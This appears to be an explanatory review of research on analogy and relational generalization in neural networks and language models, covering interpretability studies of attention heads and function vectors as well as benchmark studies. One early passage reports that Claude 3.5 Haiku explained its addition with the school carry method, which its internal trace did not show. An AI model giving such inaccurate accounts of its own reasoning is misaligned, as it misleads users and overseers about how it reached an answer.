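Addition appears in many settings, so researchers can look for a mechanism that a language model uses in several of them. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an attempt to do this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model the company released in 2024. The researchers look for features, patterns of activity inside the model that they can match to something recognisable, such as "a number ending in 9". They then trace which features influence which others, and check some of these links by changing a feature and observing the output.

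"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes two paths that work in parallel when a language model adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the size of the answer. Its features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. The other path finds the last digit exactly, using the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a sum ending in 5. Combining the two results gives 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

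The second path uses a memorised table, much as people remember that 6 + 9 is 15. A single entry gives the last digit of every sum in which one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, which covers 200 of the 10,000 possible sums of two numbers below 100. So a system can generalise by memorising a small part of a problem and reusing it widely.

When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the method taught in school of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. They found no sign of this method in the trace. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating people's explanations, and separately learned to do them. A tester therefore can't establish which rule a system follows by asking it.

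The finding closest to the bananas example is in the technical account, published in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online series of research papers. The researchers searched ordinary text for places where the "6 plus 9" feature was active, and many of them did not look like sums. One was a table of astronomical measurements. An observation began at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the model predicted that this one would end at minute 45. Another was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so the publication year of volume 36 is 1959 plus 36, or 1995.

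An active feature might not affect the output, so the researchers intervened. In the citation, they replaced the feature for 6 plus 9 with the one for 9 plus 9, and the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. The new last digit matches the substituted sum, which is good evidence that the model was using the same component to date a journal article as to do a bare sum. The two tasks share the relation "is the sum of", although their objects differ.

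The citation may still be in-distribution, because academic citations are common in the text that language models learn from, and the model may have had plenty of practice at dating journals. Anthropic also warns that its tracing captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts. The researchers could not say how the model recognises that a case calls for addition, as the bananas do and the jug of water and alcohol does not.

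### Invented commands

Critics had long doubted that neural networks could apply a relation to new material at all. Marcus recalls that few people believed him when he reported in 1998 that networks had great trouble generalising identity, the relation of being the same. Researchers have since built tests with invented rules so that they can control exactly what a network has and hasn't seen.

*Generalization without Systematicity* (2018), by Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni, introduced SCAN, one of the best known of these tests. It consists of about 20,000 simple commands, each paired with the actions that carry it out. "Walk twice", for example, is paired with WALK WALK. When the researchers held back a random fifth of the commands for testing, networks got over 99% of them right. The researchers then trained networks on "jump" by itself, along with many commands using other verbs, and tested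 them on commands such as "jump twice". Anyone who knows "walk", "walk twice" and "jump" can work out what "jump twice" means, but the best network got about 1% of these commands right.

Five years later, Lake and Baroni largely overcame this failure in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023). They used meta-learning, in which a network trains on many small tasks to get better at learning new ones. Each task changed the meanings of the words and included some examples. The network therefore could not rely on memorised meanings and had to infer from the examples what each word meant and how the words combined. It made errors on fewer than 1% of the "jump" commands. In a separate test with nonsense words for patterns of coloured circles, it scored roughly 80%, about the same as people.

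So an ordinary network can learn to combine words systematically without built-in rules of grammar. But the practice tasks had given it practice with requests to use a new word as it would the others. It had no such practice with command sequences longer than any in its training, and it got every one wrong.

In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Zhou, Schärli and colleagues took another approach to length. They gave an OpenAI model 14 examples and had it break each command into shorter ones and solve those first. It got at least 99% right, even on the long commands. SCAN had been public for years, so it may have been in the model's training data. But the same model got only 16% right with a standard prompt for step-by-step reasoning, so memory alone can't explain the result.

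### Matrix puzzles and matching shapes

In *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks* (2018), Santoro, Barrett and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind tested neural networks on relations between pictures, using puzzles adapted from the matrix puzzles in IQ tests. In these puzzles, a grid of panels follows a hidden pattern and the solver picks the missing panel. A program generated the puzzles from relations, such as "progression", and attributes, such as colour and size. The researchers could therefore train a network on puzzles where, say, only the colour of lines formed a progression, and test it on puzzles where the size of shapes did.

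On new puzzles of the kinds used in training, the best results were just above 75%. Networks also did well with familiar relations in new combinations and with values between those they had seen. They did much worse at applying a familiar relation to a new attribute, the equivalent of the step from apples to bananas. They also did worse on values outside the training range, such as light objects after training on dark ones.

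The researchers also trained a network to both solve each puzzle and name the relation behind it, which improved its results. It chose the right panel 87% of the time when it had inferred the correct relation, and 32% of the time when it had not. One would expect this gap if the network used the relation to find the answer, but some of the gap may arise because easy puzzles make both tasks easier. A stronger test would be swapping the inferred relation for another and seeing whether the answer changes, as Anthropic did with the digits.

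Later networks nearly solved the standard version of the puzzles but made little progress on the hardest one. The network in *Learning to Reason over Visual Objects* (Mondal, Webb and Cohen, 2023) first divided each panel into separate objects. It scored about 98% on puzzles like those in training, but about 20% on puzzles with values outside the training range. Guessing among the eight options would give 12.5%.

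Sameness between two shapes is an even simpler relation, which ducklings and bees can learn. Quanta Magazine's *Same or Different?* describes tests of convolutional networks on it up to 2021. In 2018 Matthew Ricci, Junkyung Kim and Thomas Serre trained such networks on pairs of irregular outlines. Accuracy on new pairs reached 75%, but fell when the shapes were larger or further apart. Christina Funke and Judy Borowski then raised accuracy above 90% with a network of 50 layers instead of six, but did not test it on other kinds of image. Guillermo Puebla and Jeffrey Bowers ran that test on four networks and found that drawing the outlines two pixels thick instead of one often reduced a network's accuracy from near perfect to barely above chance.

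Puebla concluded that convolutional networks were very unlikely to solve the problem by themselves. Funke and Santoro both thought this went too far, and Santoro pointed out that the researcher's job is to find the conditions under which a network does learn the function. Two years later, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues reported such conditions in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023). They took networks already trained on large collections of images and trained them further to judge sameness. Some of the transformers were almost perfect on kinds of image missing from this further training. Training on plain shapes without colour or texture worked best, presumably because it left the networks fewer features to use in place of the relation.

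This result weakens Garrett Kenyon's claim that deep networks can't learn by analogy, since his main evidence was a failure to learn sameness. It doesn't show that every network will learn sameness, and the earlier networks got most ordinary test pairs right without learning it.

### Word problems with the details changed

School mathematics allows a similar test on language models, because the story of a problem can change without changing the calculation. For *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues took 100 questions from GSM8K, a widely used collection of grade-school word problems, and turned each into a template with blanks for the names and numbers. They then generated 50 versions from each template.

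Changing the names had a fairly small effect, but changing the numbers lowered every model's accuracy. That drop is consistent with the models partly remembering the published questions, but larger numbers can also lower accuracy by making the arithmetic harder.

The researchers' other change, adding a clause that sounds relevant but isn't, is easier to interpret. In one problem, a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. Size doesn't affect the total, which is 190, but some models subtracted the five and answered 185. In Gentner's terms, they failed to drop an attribute. They may have been following a shortcut of using every number given, because nearly every number in a school problem is needed. Accuracy fell by up to 65 percentage points, and by 17.5 points for o1-preview, an early OpenAI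 reasoning model that writes out long intermediate work before answering.

Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Counterfactuals*, altered word problems in the opposite way, by withholding a number. In one problem, catering trays cost $68 each before a 14% discount, each tray carries an unstated service fee, and six trays come to $353.88. The solver has to work out that the fee is 50 cents and apply it to an order of eleven trays, which comes to $648.78. The easier version includes the fee.

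| Model | Fee or other quantity stated | Same quantity hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 95.1% | 82.2% |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 68.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 88.5% | 73.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.4% | 39.0% |

Part of this drop is expected, because the hidden version takes more steps. The models in both studies all date from 2025 or earlier. Today's models can do far harder mathematics and would probably handle kiwi problems much better. Confirming this would require measuring the gap between their scores on the original problems and on the altered versions, because a higher score on the originals alone would not be enough.

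### Procedures learned in one form and needed in another

Many developers train language models heavily on computer code, partly in the hope that the reasoning will carry over to problems in ordinary words. Two recent studies tested this directly, with conflicting results.

*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (Lin, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) uses planning problems. For example, making a salad requires preparing the vegetables (30 minutes) and the dressing (10 minutes), then combining them (5 minutes). With enough helpers, the first two steps can happen at once, so the shortest possible time is 35 minutes. The researchers wrote each problem in three forms: as a story, as a graph whose points are the steps, and as input to a computer program. All three have the same solution, which is the total time of the longest chain of steps that must follow one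 another.

They trained models from three families, with 1 to 8 billion weights, on one form at a time and tested them on all three. Whichever of four training methods they used, learning from graphs or code did not reliably help with the stories. One model that had trained on graphs added up all the times in a story, which for the salad would give 45 minutes. It seems to have learned to find the longest chain in a graph but not to recognize one in a recipe.

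The order of training made a large difference. A model with 1.5 billion weights solved 69.8% of the stories after training on stories alone. With the same amount of training, but with the first half spent on graphs, it solved 78.2%, as many as GPT-4o did without special training. Training on stories first and graphs second gave only 43.1%, and mixing the two gave 38.2%. The model may have learned the procedure quickly from the graphs, then learned from the stories where to apply it. But starting with code instead of graphs did not help, perhaps because the small model never became good at the code problems.

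Lin and colleagues interpret the successes as analogy, using a measure based on Gentner's theory. They compared two predictors of whether the model would solve a problem: how closely the problem's structure matched the few training examples most like it, and how many training examples it roughly resembled. The first predicted success slightly better. For the model trained on graphs and then stories, its correlation with success was 0.265, compared with 0.245 for the second. Both correlations are weak and the difference between them is small, so they only weakly support the interpretation.

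Vashishtha and colleagues did find transfer from code to words. They trained models on short programs that contained a hidden number. Given one input and its output, the model had to work out the hidden number, as with the service fee, and then say what the output would have been for a different input. Some models learned by imitating a stronger model's worked solutions. Others learned by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever produced the correct ones.

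The table gives the share of programs that the largest of these models, with 7 billion weights, got exactly right.

| Type of program | Before training | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like those in training | 13.9% | 59.0% | 67.8% |
| Longer, with more branches | 28.2% | 41.7% | 58.3% |
| Several hidden numbers | 17.9% | 23.3% | 36.3% |
| Repeating loops | 3.3% | 2.1% | 8.1% |

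On the worded problems with a hidden quantity, reinforcement learning on code improved the models at all three sizes tested, while imitation did not help. In their written reasoning, models trained by imitation tended to abandon the method on unfamiliar problems. Some assumed an arbitrary value for the hidden number, and others tried every possible value in turn. Models trained by reinforcement learning more often kept to the method but made mistakes in the calculation, which helps to explain the 8.1% on loops. A model can therefore transfer a strategy to new problems long before it can solve them reliably.

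The difference between reinforcement learning and imitation doesn't fully explain when training transfers. Lin and colleagues used the same reinforcement learning method on the same three Qwen models, and training on code or graphs still failed to carry over reliably to stories. One possible reason is that the catering problem is explicitly about what would change if the order were larger, much like the program problems, whereas a recipe isn't obviously a graph. If so, the models in the planning study had trouble noticing the match, and perhaps also applying it.

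Lin and colleagues say that people, unlike their models, can transfer a procedure after minimal exposure. But most of the students who had just memorised the fortress story did not use it without a hint. Nobody gave the models a hint that a recipe could be drawn as a graph. Adding one to the prompt would help show whether the models had not learned the procedure or had learned it but needed a hint to use it.

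## What inside a language model carries a relation to new words

When a model gets an analogy wrong, researchers can't tell from its answer whether it lacked the relation or had it and failed to apply it. They can sometimes tell which by recording the numbers inside the model as it works, then changing some of them to see whether the answer changes.

### Adding and subtracting words

In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues published word2vec, a method that turns each word into a vector, or list of numbers, by learning which words tend to appear together. They reported that simple sums on these vectors could complete analogies:

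king − man + woman ≈ queen

To see why this might work, suppose each vector had only two numbers, one for how royal a word is and one for how female. Real vectors have many more, and few have such a clear meaning. Let king be (9, 1), man (2, 1) and woman (2, 8). Subtracting man from king leaves (7, 0), and adding that to woman gives (9, 8). If queen is the word nearest to (9, 8), the step that leads from man to king also leads from woman to queen.

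The evidence was weaker than this famous example suggests. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, tried the same arithmetic inside Llama-2-7b, a language model with 7 billion weights. They checked, for example, whether Athens − Greece + China came closer to Beijing than to any other word in that part of the test. The sums worked 47% of the time with the model's unaltered vectors. Those vectors also hold information about spelling and grammar, and filtering them first to bring out each word's meaning raised the success rate to 80%. In some grammatical tasks, the nearest word was often one of the three already in the sum.

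Adding the same vector to every word cannot represent some relations. If it turned each word into its opposite, possible − impossible would have to equal impossible − possible. These differences are negatives of each other, so both would be zero and the two words would have identical vectors. Similarly, if adding the same vector turned each word into its first letter, all words beginning with R would share one vector.

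In these tests a person also chose which vectors to add and subtract. *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) found that language models with 124 million to 176 billion weights sometimes do similar arithmetic themselves. When a model completes "Poland is to Warsaw as China is to", a key step is adding a vector that helps turn a country into its capital. The models did this only when the task drew on facts from training, not when the answer was in the prompt. A model has no stored facts about a made-up word, so it needs some other way to carry a relation to it.

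### Attention and repeated sequences

A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector for each one. In every layer, components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. From each token's vector, a head calculates three others: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones. The better the match, the more of the matching token's value it copies:

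output for token i = sum over j of a(i, j) · value(j)

The share a(i, j) grows with the match between query i and key j, and the shares for each token add up to 1. Because keys and values are separate, a head can match tokens on one property and copy a different property.

Induction heads, which Catherine Olsson and colleagues described in 2022, use attention to continue a repeated sequence. If a prompt contains "iac ilege" and later "iac" again, an induction head at the second "iac" gives most weight to the token that followed the first one and copies it, so the model predicts "ilege". This works even if neither word appeared in the model's training data. To find such heads, researchers feed a model the same random sequence twice and measure how much weight each head gives to the token that came next the first time. This test identifies what a head does, but researchers would have to remove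 the head to find out whether the model needs it.

Feucht and colleagues distinguish induction heads that copy exact tokens from those that copy meanings, and built their filter for meaning from 80 of the latter. Neither kind is enough to carry a relation to new words. If a prompt contains "iac ilege iac" and then "ks ixe", an ordinary induction head has no earlier "ixe" whose next token it could copy.

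### Carrying a task from one prompt to another

A language model can learn a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. For instance, given "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", it may answer "dirty". Eric Todd and colleagues found that a small set of attention heads carries much of the information about which task to do. Researchers can add up these heads' outputs to get a function vector, then insert it into the model as it processes a different prompt to make it do the same task.

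Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, located these heads by first spoiling the prompt. In "house → cold, eagle → small, clean →", the examples no longer show opposites. The researchers ran the model on the spoiled prompt but replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts. The head's score is

probability of "dirty" with the transplant − probability of "dirty" without it

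A high score means that the head's output alone helps to restore the missing relation. Most heads scored about zero.

If a function vector carried only the relation "is the opposite of", it should stay much the same however the question is laid out. Opiełka and colleagues tested this with seven relations in four Llama and Qwen models, the largest with 72 billion weights. Function vectors for the same relation were almost completely different when they came from open-ended and from multiple-choice prompts. Some other heads responded to each relation in a similar way in every format, and the researchers added up these heads' outputs to make "concept vectors". In all four models, the five highest-scoring heads for function vectors and the five for concept vectors had none in common.

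The researchers then gave Llama-3.1 70B a prompt that mixed opposites with translations into French and ended with "salty". Without intervention, the model assigned a 49% probability to the start of the French word for "salty" and 2% to "sweet". The table shows which continuation gained the most probability, in percentage points, when the researchers added a vector for opposites.

| Prompts the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
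|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| Open-ended, French | start of a French word, +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple-choice, English | opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

The function vector carried the language or layout of its original prompts as well as the relation. The concept vector came closer to Gentner's account of analogy, in which only the relation carries over. But concept vectors generally had weaker effects when the formats matched, and almost none on prompts without examples. The models therefore contain a fairly general version of the relation, but their answers depend mostly on a version tied to the format.

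### From "iac ilege iac" to "ks ixe ks"

*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) gives a more detailed account of how a model might carry a relation to words it has no reason to associate. One prompt contains "iac ilege iac", "ptest yi ptest" and the unfinished "ks ixe", which the model should complete with "ks". This pattern is ABA, and other prompts use ABB, as in "iac ilege ilege". Gary Marcus and colleagues used similar patterns in 1999 to test whether seven-month-old infants learn rules. The tokens are random, so only the relation of sameness determines the answer. With two examples in the prompt, Llama-3.1 70B got 95% right.

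According to Yang and colleagues, the model does this in three stages, each with its own attention heads. In the early layers, symbol abstraction heads turn words into roles. At the second "iac", such a head matches on the word itself and so gives most weight to the first "iac", but it copies mainly that token's place in the example. The vector for the second "iac" now includes something like "same as the first item", or A for short. The same thing happens at the second "ptest", so two examples with no words in common now share a description.

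In the middle layers, symbolic induction heads continue the pattern of roles. At the end of the prompt, they give most weight to the last item of each complete example. Both of these items have the role A, so the heads predict another A, but not yet a specific word. Retrieval heads in later layers then find the item with role A in the unfinished example and copy its word, "ks".

To test this account, the researchers transplanted activity between prompts, much as Anthropic's researchers did with digits in Claude. Their second prompt was "ilege iac iac", "yi ptest ptest" and "ixe ks". It follows the ABB pattern, but the right answer is still "ks", and each complete example still ends in the same word as before. The researchers copied the output of individual heads at the ends of these examples to the same places in the first prompt. The transplant should make no difference if a head carried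 only the word. If it carried the word's role, the model should treat "ks ixe" as the start of an ABB pattern and favour "ixe", which is wrong for both prompts. Transplanting the output of a few heads in the early layers had this effect. The researchers identified the symbolic induction heads by doing the same transplant at the end of the prompt. To find the retrieval heads, they kept the pattern the same and swapped the two words of the unfinished example.

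They also removed heads, starting with those that had the strongest effect. For each of the three kinds, the probability of the right answer soon fell to zero. When they instead removed the heads with the weakest effect in the same layers, they had to remove almost every head in the model to get the same drop.

Yang and colleagues found that the outputs of the heads for the first two stages still held some information about the particular tokens. But a simple classifier trained on one set of words to tell ABA from ABB was over 98% accurate on a completely different set, so part of the output must represent the pattern independently of the words.

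The researchers found all three kinds of head in every Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 model they tested. The four versions of GPT-2, an older model, did poorly on the task and showed no robust evidence of symbol abstraction heads. The three stages also appeared in two other tasks, which used analogies between strings of letters and analogies based on synonyms and opposites. The heads used for the word analogies overlapped little with those used for the other tasks, so the models seem to apply the same strategy with different heads rather than use one general mechanism for analogy.

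The symbolic induction heads were largely the same heads that produce function vectors, with a correlation of 0.86 between the two scores. Their correlation with ordinary induction heads was only 0.11. For this task, then, a function vector is something like the prediction "the next item is an A".

### How far a transplant moves accuracy

Llama-3.1 70B is good at this task after two examples, so there is little room to improve it. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, studied Gemma 2-2B, a much smaller model that needs more examples. On ABA patterns, Gemma got 17% right with one example and 99% with ten. Wessel recorded the activity of the relevant heads on prompts with ten examples and inserted it into prompts with one example or none. Prompts with no examples have no right answer, so accuracy on them is how often the model followed the pattern in the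 prompts where the activity was recorded.

| Examples in the prompt | Intervention | Accuracy on ABA |
|---|---|---|
| One | None | 17% |
| One | Transplant to all three kinds of head | 88% |
| One | Transplant to retrieval heads only | 67% |
| None | None | 1% |
| None | Transplant to symbolic induction and retrieval heads | 56% |
| None | Transplant to retrieval heads only | 18% |
| None | Function vector added | 86% |
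| None | Function vector added, symbolic induction heads removed | 65% |
| None | Function vector added, retrieval heads removed | 13% |

The 56% accuracy came from transplants to only 16 of the model's 208 heads, while transplants to random other heads left accuracy below 1%. Given the same unfinished example, the model repeated its first word after a transplant from an ABA prompt and its second word after a transplant from an ABB prompt. A function vector could largely replace the symbolic induction heads, but it was of little use without retrieval heads to turn the role into a word. Wessel concludes that the weights already contain the machinery for the task and that examples in the prompt strengthen the signal passing through it.

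Wessel tested whether the transplant still works when the two prompts have no words in common, using only the symbolic induction heads. In Llama 3.1-8B, accuracy on ABA patterns rose to 83% whether or not the prompts shared words. In Gemma 2-2B, a transplant from a prompt with different words had about two-thirds of the full effect, and in Qwen 3-4B about half. In the smaller models, the rule therefore seems to be partly tied to particular words.

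### Training that produces roles

Because these models learned from enormous collections of text, it is hard to say what led them to develop such heads. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on ABA and ABB patterns, with one complete example in each prompt. For each pattern, they measured the average activity at the end of that example, then replaced one pattern's average with the other's. The "flip rate" is how often this swap changed the network's answer to the one that fits the other pattern. A high flip rate indicates that the network relies on roles.

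More varied training data raised the flip rate. It was near zero after training on 200 different prompts and 100% after training on 100,000. With a vocabulary of 50 words it was zero, and with 500 or more it was close to 100%. With 100 words, it was 5% when there were two patterns to learn and 95% when there were ten.

Li and Webb also introduced a shortcut by letting some words appear only as A and others only as B. As the share of such words rose from none to all, the flip rate fell from 98% to near zero, while accuracy on ordinary test prompts stayed near 100%. When all the words had fixed roles in training and the researchers then reversed those roles, networks with a vocabulary of 100 words failed, but networks with larger vocabularies still succeeded. With little variety, some networks came to rely on roles only after much more training than they needed to get the answers right, a delay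 like the one in modular addition.

The type of network mattered less. Li and Webb's plain network, which had no attention, reached a flip rate of 100%, although it took about twice as long to train. It received all the tokens together, so it could combine information from them without attention. A transformer without attention cannot do this, which may explain why *Counterfactual reasoning* (Miller, Schölkopf and Guo, 2025) found that such a transformer made no use of the examples in its prompt.

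Li and Webb's transformers had the same design and size as the smallest GPT-2, so GPT-2's failure probably had more to do with its training than with a lack of capacity. However, the transformers developed only symbol abstraction heads. They applied the pattern by rotating internal vectors, without symbolic induction or retrieval heads. Li and Webb suspect that a wider range of patterns is needed to produce those two kinds.

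### Where an analogy breaks down

Analogies between real words and stories depend on knowledge as well as on roles. In *The Curious Case of Analogies*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) examined where Llama-2-13B, Gemma-7B and Qwen2.5-14B fail on analogies such as "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to". They kept only analogies for which the model stated both facts correctly when asked directly, so missing knowledge of who wrote *1984* could not explain a failure. They also left out analogies that the model could complete from the last part alone, which in this example is "*1984* is to".

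The researchers used the model itself to put its internal vectors into words. The vectors for "Jane Austen" and "*1984*" contained information about the author and the book whether the model succeeded or failed, but the relation "author of" was much easier to recover when it succeeded.

They then tried to correct the model's failures by replacing the opening pair with one from an analogy the model had completed correctly, such as another book and its author. If the model still failed, they copied its internal vector for the second item ("Jane Austen" in the example) to the word "as", which links the two pairs.

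| Share of failures fixed | Gemma-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a new first pair | 38.4% | 35.6% | 32.3% |
| By the transplant, among those remaining | 38.1% | 30.5% | 25.9% |
| By either repair, among all failures | 61.9% | 55.3% | 49.8% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that models sometimes fail to extract the relation and sometimes extract it but fail to apply it to the new words. They note that people mostly have trouble with extraction and find applying the relation fairly easy. The repairs probably work less well than the figures indicate. The researchers chose cases the model had failed on, so almost any change to the prompt might have fixed a few. They also tested only three relations and reported transplant results for whichever layers worked best.

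Lee and colleagues also gave models a story and asked which of two others was analogous to it, where the wrong option used similar nouns to the original. They counted the pairs of words, one from each story, that were each other's closest match inside the model. This resembles the one-to-one pairing in Gentner's theory. In one example, water in the first story paired with air in the second, and house with lungs. When a model chose correctly, the original story had more such pairs with the analogous story than with the wrong one. The reverse was true in most layers when the model chose wrongly. This is a correlation, since the researchers did not alter the pairings to see whether the choice changed.

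### What a probe finds and what the model answers

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to recover information from a model's internal activity. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026) compared probes with the answers models gave when asked directly, using two tasks. One was to rank phrases from Augustine's Latin sermons by how closely they paralleled a given phrase, as "health might be wounded" parallels "life might die". The other was to find stories that illustrated the same proverb. A score of 1 means all the true matches came first.

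For the sermons, a probe of a Llama 3 model with 1 billion weights scored 0.93, while the model's own answers scored 0.18. McGovern and colleagues interpret the gap as knowledge that the model contains but can't use. However, parallel phrases usually stand close together in a sermon, and ranking phrases by distance alone scored 0.98. The probe may therefore have relied on the phrases' positions rather than the relation between them. The model's own answers couldn't draw on position, because the prompts listed the candidates in random order. The probe was also trained on labelled examples. The comparison therefore can't establish that the model had identified the parallels.

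For the stories, both methods scored about 0.35. But the Llama models' answers ranked the true match above a wrong candidate less than half the time, which is no better than guessing. Two much stronger models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, scored about 0.82 on the stories and at least 0.90 on the sermons when asked directly. Nobody probed these two because outside researchers don't have access to their internal activity.

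### Whether models "only match patterns"

The experiments with random tokens show that a language model can do more than reproduce sequences of words like those in its training text. Nothing in that text could indicate whether "ks" or "ixe" should come next, and a transplant from a prompt with entirely different words can change which one the model chooses. Critics have called language models "stochastic parrots" and engines of "approximate retrieval", and these results refute them if they mean that a model can only reproduce such sequences.

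The claim that everything a language model does is matching has some merit, because attention works by comparing vectors. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) describes in-context learning as retrieval, though only in a narrow setting where models with 3 to 4 billion weights label short sentences after seeing up to twelve examples. Yang and colleagues' mechanism also ends in retrieval, but it retrieves a word by its role. On Gentner's account, people also draw analogies by matching things according to their roles in a shared relation.

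Marcus argued that abstract reasoning requires symbols, meaning variables that can stand for anything. Many who agreed believed engineers would have to build them in. Yang and colleagues' results support the need for something like variables, at least for this task, and Li and Webb's show that networks can learn them from varied examples.

Researchers still disagree about how general the learned relations are. Sameness is about as simple as a relation can be, and the layout of these prompts already shows which items correspond. The evidence for opposites is more mixed, because the vectors that drive a model's answers change with the format of the question. Some dependence on content does not necessarily count against a model, since people also reason better about some subjects than others.

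## Testing language models on analogies

Continuing "iac ilege iac" tests a single relation, sameness. To compare language models with people on a wider range of relations, researchers have often used puzzles about rows of letters. If a b c d changes to a b c e, what should i j k l change to? Most people answer i j k m, because e comes after d and m comes after l. The answer i j k e fits the example equally well, on the rule that the last letter becomes an e. The answer researchers mark as correct is therefore the one people tend to prefer.

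The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter devised these puzzles in the 1980s, and he and Melanie Mitchell wrote a program called Copycat to solve them. Hofstadter wanted to study analogy with as little outside knowledge as possible, so the two even ruled out puzzles that require arithmetic on letters, such as working out that t comes eleven places after i.

Copycat keeps the letters in a workspace, where many small routines look for relations among them. Each relation they find activates a concept, such as "successor", in a network of related concepts. *ARCANA* (Chen, Wang and Wang, 2026) explains the program's central idea with a harder puzzle. If a b c changes to a b d, what does x y z change to? No letter follows z, but a b c begins the alphabet and x y z ends it, which activates the concept "opposite". "Successor" can then slip to its opposite, "predecessor", and the change moves from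 the last letter to the first, which gives w y z. In Gentner's theory, a relation carries over unchanged, while Copycat can replace it with a related one that suits the new case better.

Copycat's programmers supplied its alphabet and its concepts. A language model has to get both from its training text.

### GPT-3 against college students

*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022) compared GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, with students at the University of California, Los Angeles. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in 2023. Holyoak also co-wrote the 1980 study of the fortress story.

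In the letter test, 57 students and GPT-3 attempted six kinds of problem, such as replacing a letter with its successor, removing a repeated letter or sorting a jumbled row. In some problems, the target differed from the source in other ways too. For example, the source might be a b c d → a b c e and the target i i j j k k l l, where the whole last pair has to change. GPT-3's odds of a correct answer were 1.76 times the students' odds, so if the students had got half the problems right, GPT-3 would have got 64% right. Its lead came mainly from the simplest problems, and it tended to do worse on the same kinds of problem as the students (a correlation of 0.7).

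The researchers also invented a text version of the matrix puzzles in IQ tests, with digits in place of shapes. If the rows are 2 3 4, then 3 4 5, then 4 5 and a blank, the answer is 6. GPT-3 also beat the average score of 40 students on these puzzles, though the best student solved them all. De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025), in a replication also titled *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, confirmed the matrix results with Mixtral-8x7B, a model whose weights are public.

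The students were better than GPT-3 at deciding which of two stories was analogous to a third. Both stories described events similar to those in the third, but only one had the same pattern of causes. When the characters and objects differed from those in the third story, GPT-3's choices were not reliably better than guessing. GPT-4, its successor, did better in a first trial.

Webb and colleagues also tested GPT-3 informally on Duncker's tumour puzzle. When the prompt contained only the puzzle, the model generated a solution that involved injecting a radiation source into the tumour. When the prompt also included the fortress story, it generated the converging-rays solution and correctly matched the army with the rays and the general with the doctor. With two unrelated stories added, it generated the injection solution again, but a hint to consider the stories was enough to restore the converging-rays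 solution. Most of the Michigan students had needed the same hint.

However, psychologists have written about the fortress and the tumour for decades, so GPT-3's training text probably contained both stories and an explanation of how they correspond. The model may have been recalling a famous analogy instead of drawing one.

### How a reordered alphabet tests for memory

The same doubt applies to any published test. A model may have trained on the exact question and its answer, or on so many similar ones that "i j k m" is a likely continuation. Hodel and West (2024) point out in *Response* that Webb and colleagues had told the journal's reviewers that a number of web pages discuss letter puzzles. Outside researchers could not search GPT-3's training data for such puzzles. ChatGPT produced examples when Hodel and West asked for them, but they treat this as only circumstantial evidence about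 GPT-3 because ChatGPT had trained on more data.

A counterfactual task changes one convention of a familiar task so that remembered answers no longer work. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) introduced the term in *Reasoning or Reciting?*. They reasoned that a model with a general procedure should do about as well on the altered task as on the original, while one whose procedure suits only the usual conditions should do worse. The four models they tested, including GPT-4, mostly did better than chance on the altered tasks but worse than on the originals. Wu and colleagues concluded that the models relied at least partly on procedures that don't transfer.

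If a model scores as well on the altered task as on the original, that is good evidence that it uses a general procedure. A lower score is harder to interpret because the altered task may be more difficult. Researchers therefore also check that the model understands the new convention, and they often give people the same task.

For letter puzzles, the convention to change is the order of the alphabet. Hodel and West used this one:

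xylkwbfztnjrqahvgmuopdicse

Suppose an alphabet is reordered so that v is followed by g and then m, and f is followed by z and then t. If q a h v changes to q a h m, what does k w b f change to? Only the last letter changes in the example, moving two places forward from v to m. Moving the last letter of k w b f two places forward gives k w b t.

The ordinary alphabet doesn't help, because m comes nine places before v there and f has only five letters before it. Wrong answers also help identify the solver's mistake. A solver who noticed the step of two but then used the usual order would answer k w b h, and one who copied the change literally would answer k w b m.

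Hodel and West gave problems like this to GPT-3 and to 121 students at the University of Washington. The students did about as well as on the original problems. GPT-3 got fewer than 10% right on four of the six kinds of problem. It did much better on the other two, removing a repeated letter and sorting, where the solver never has to produce a letter that isn't already in the row.

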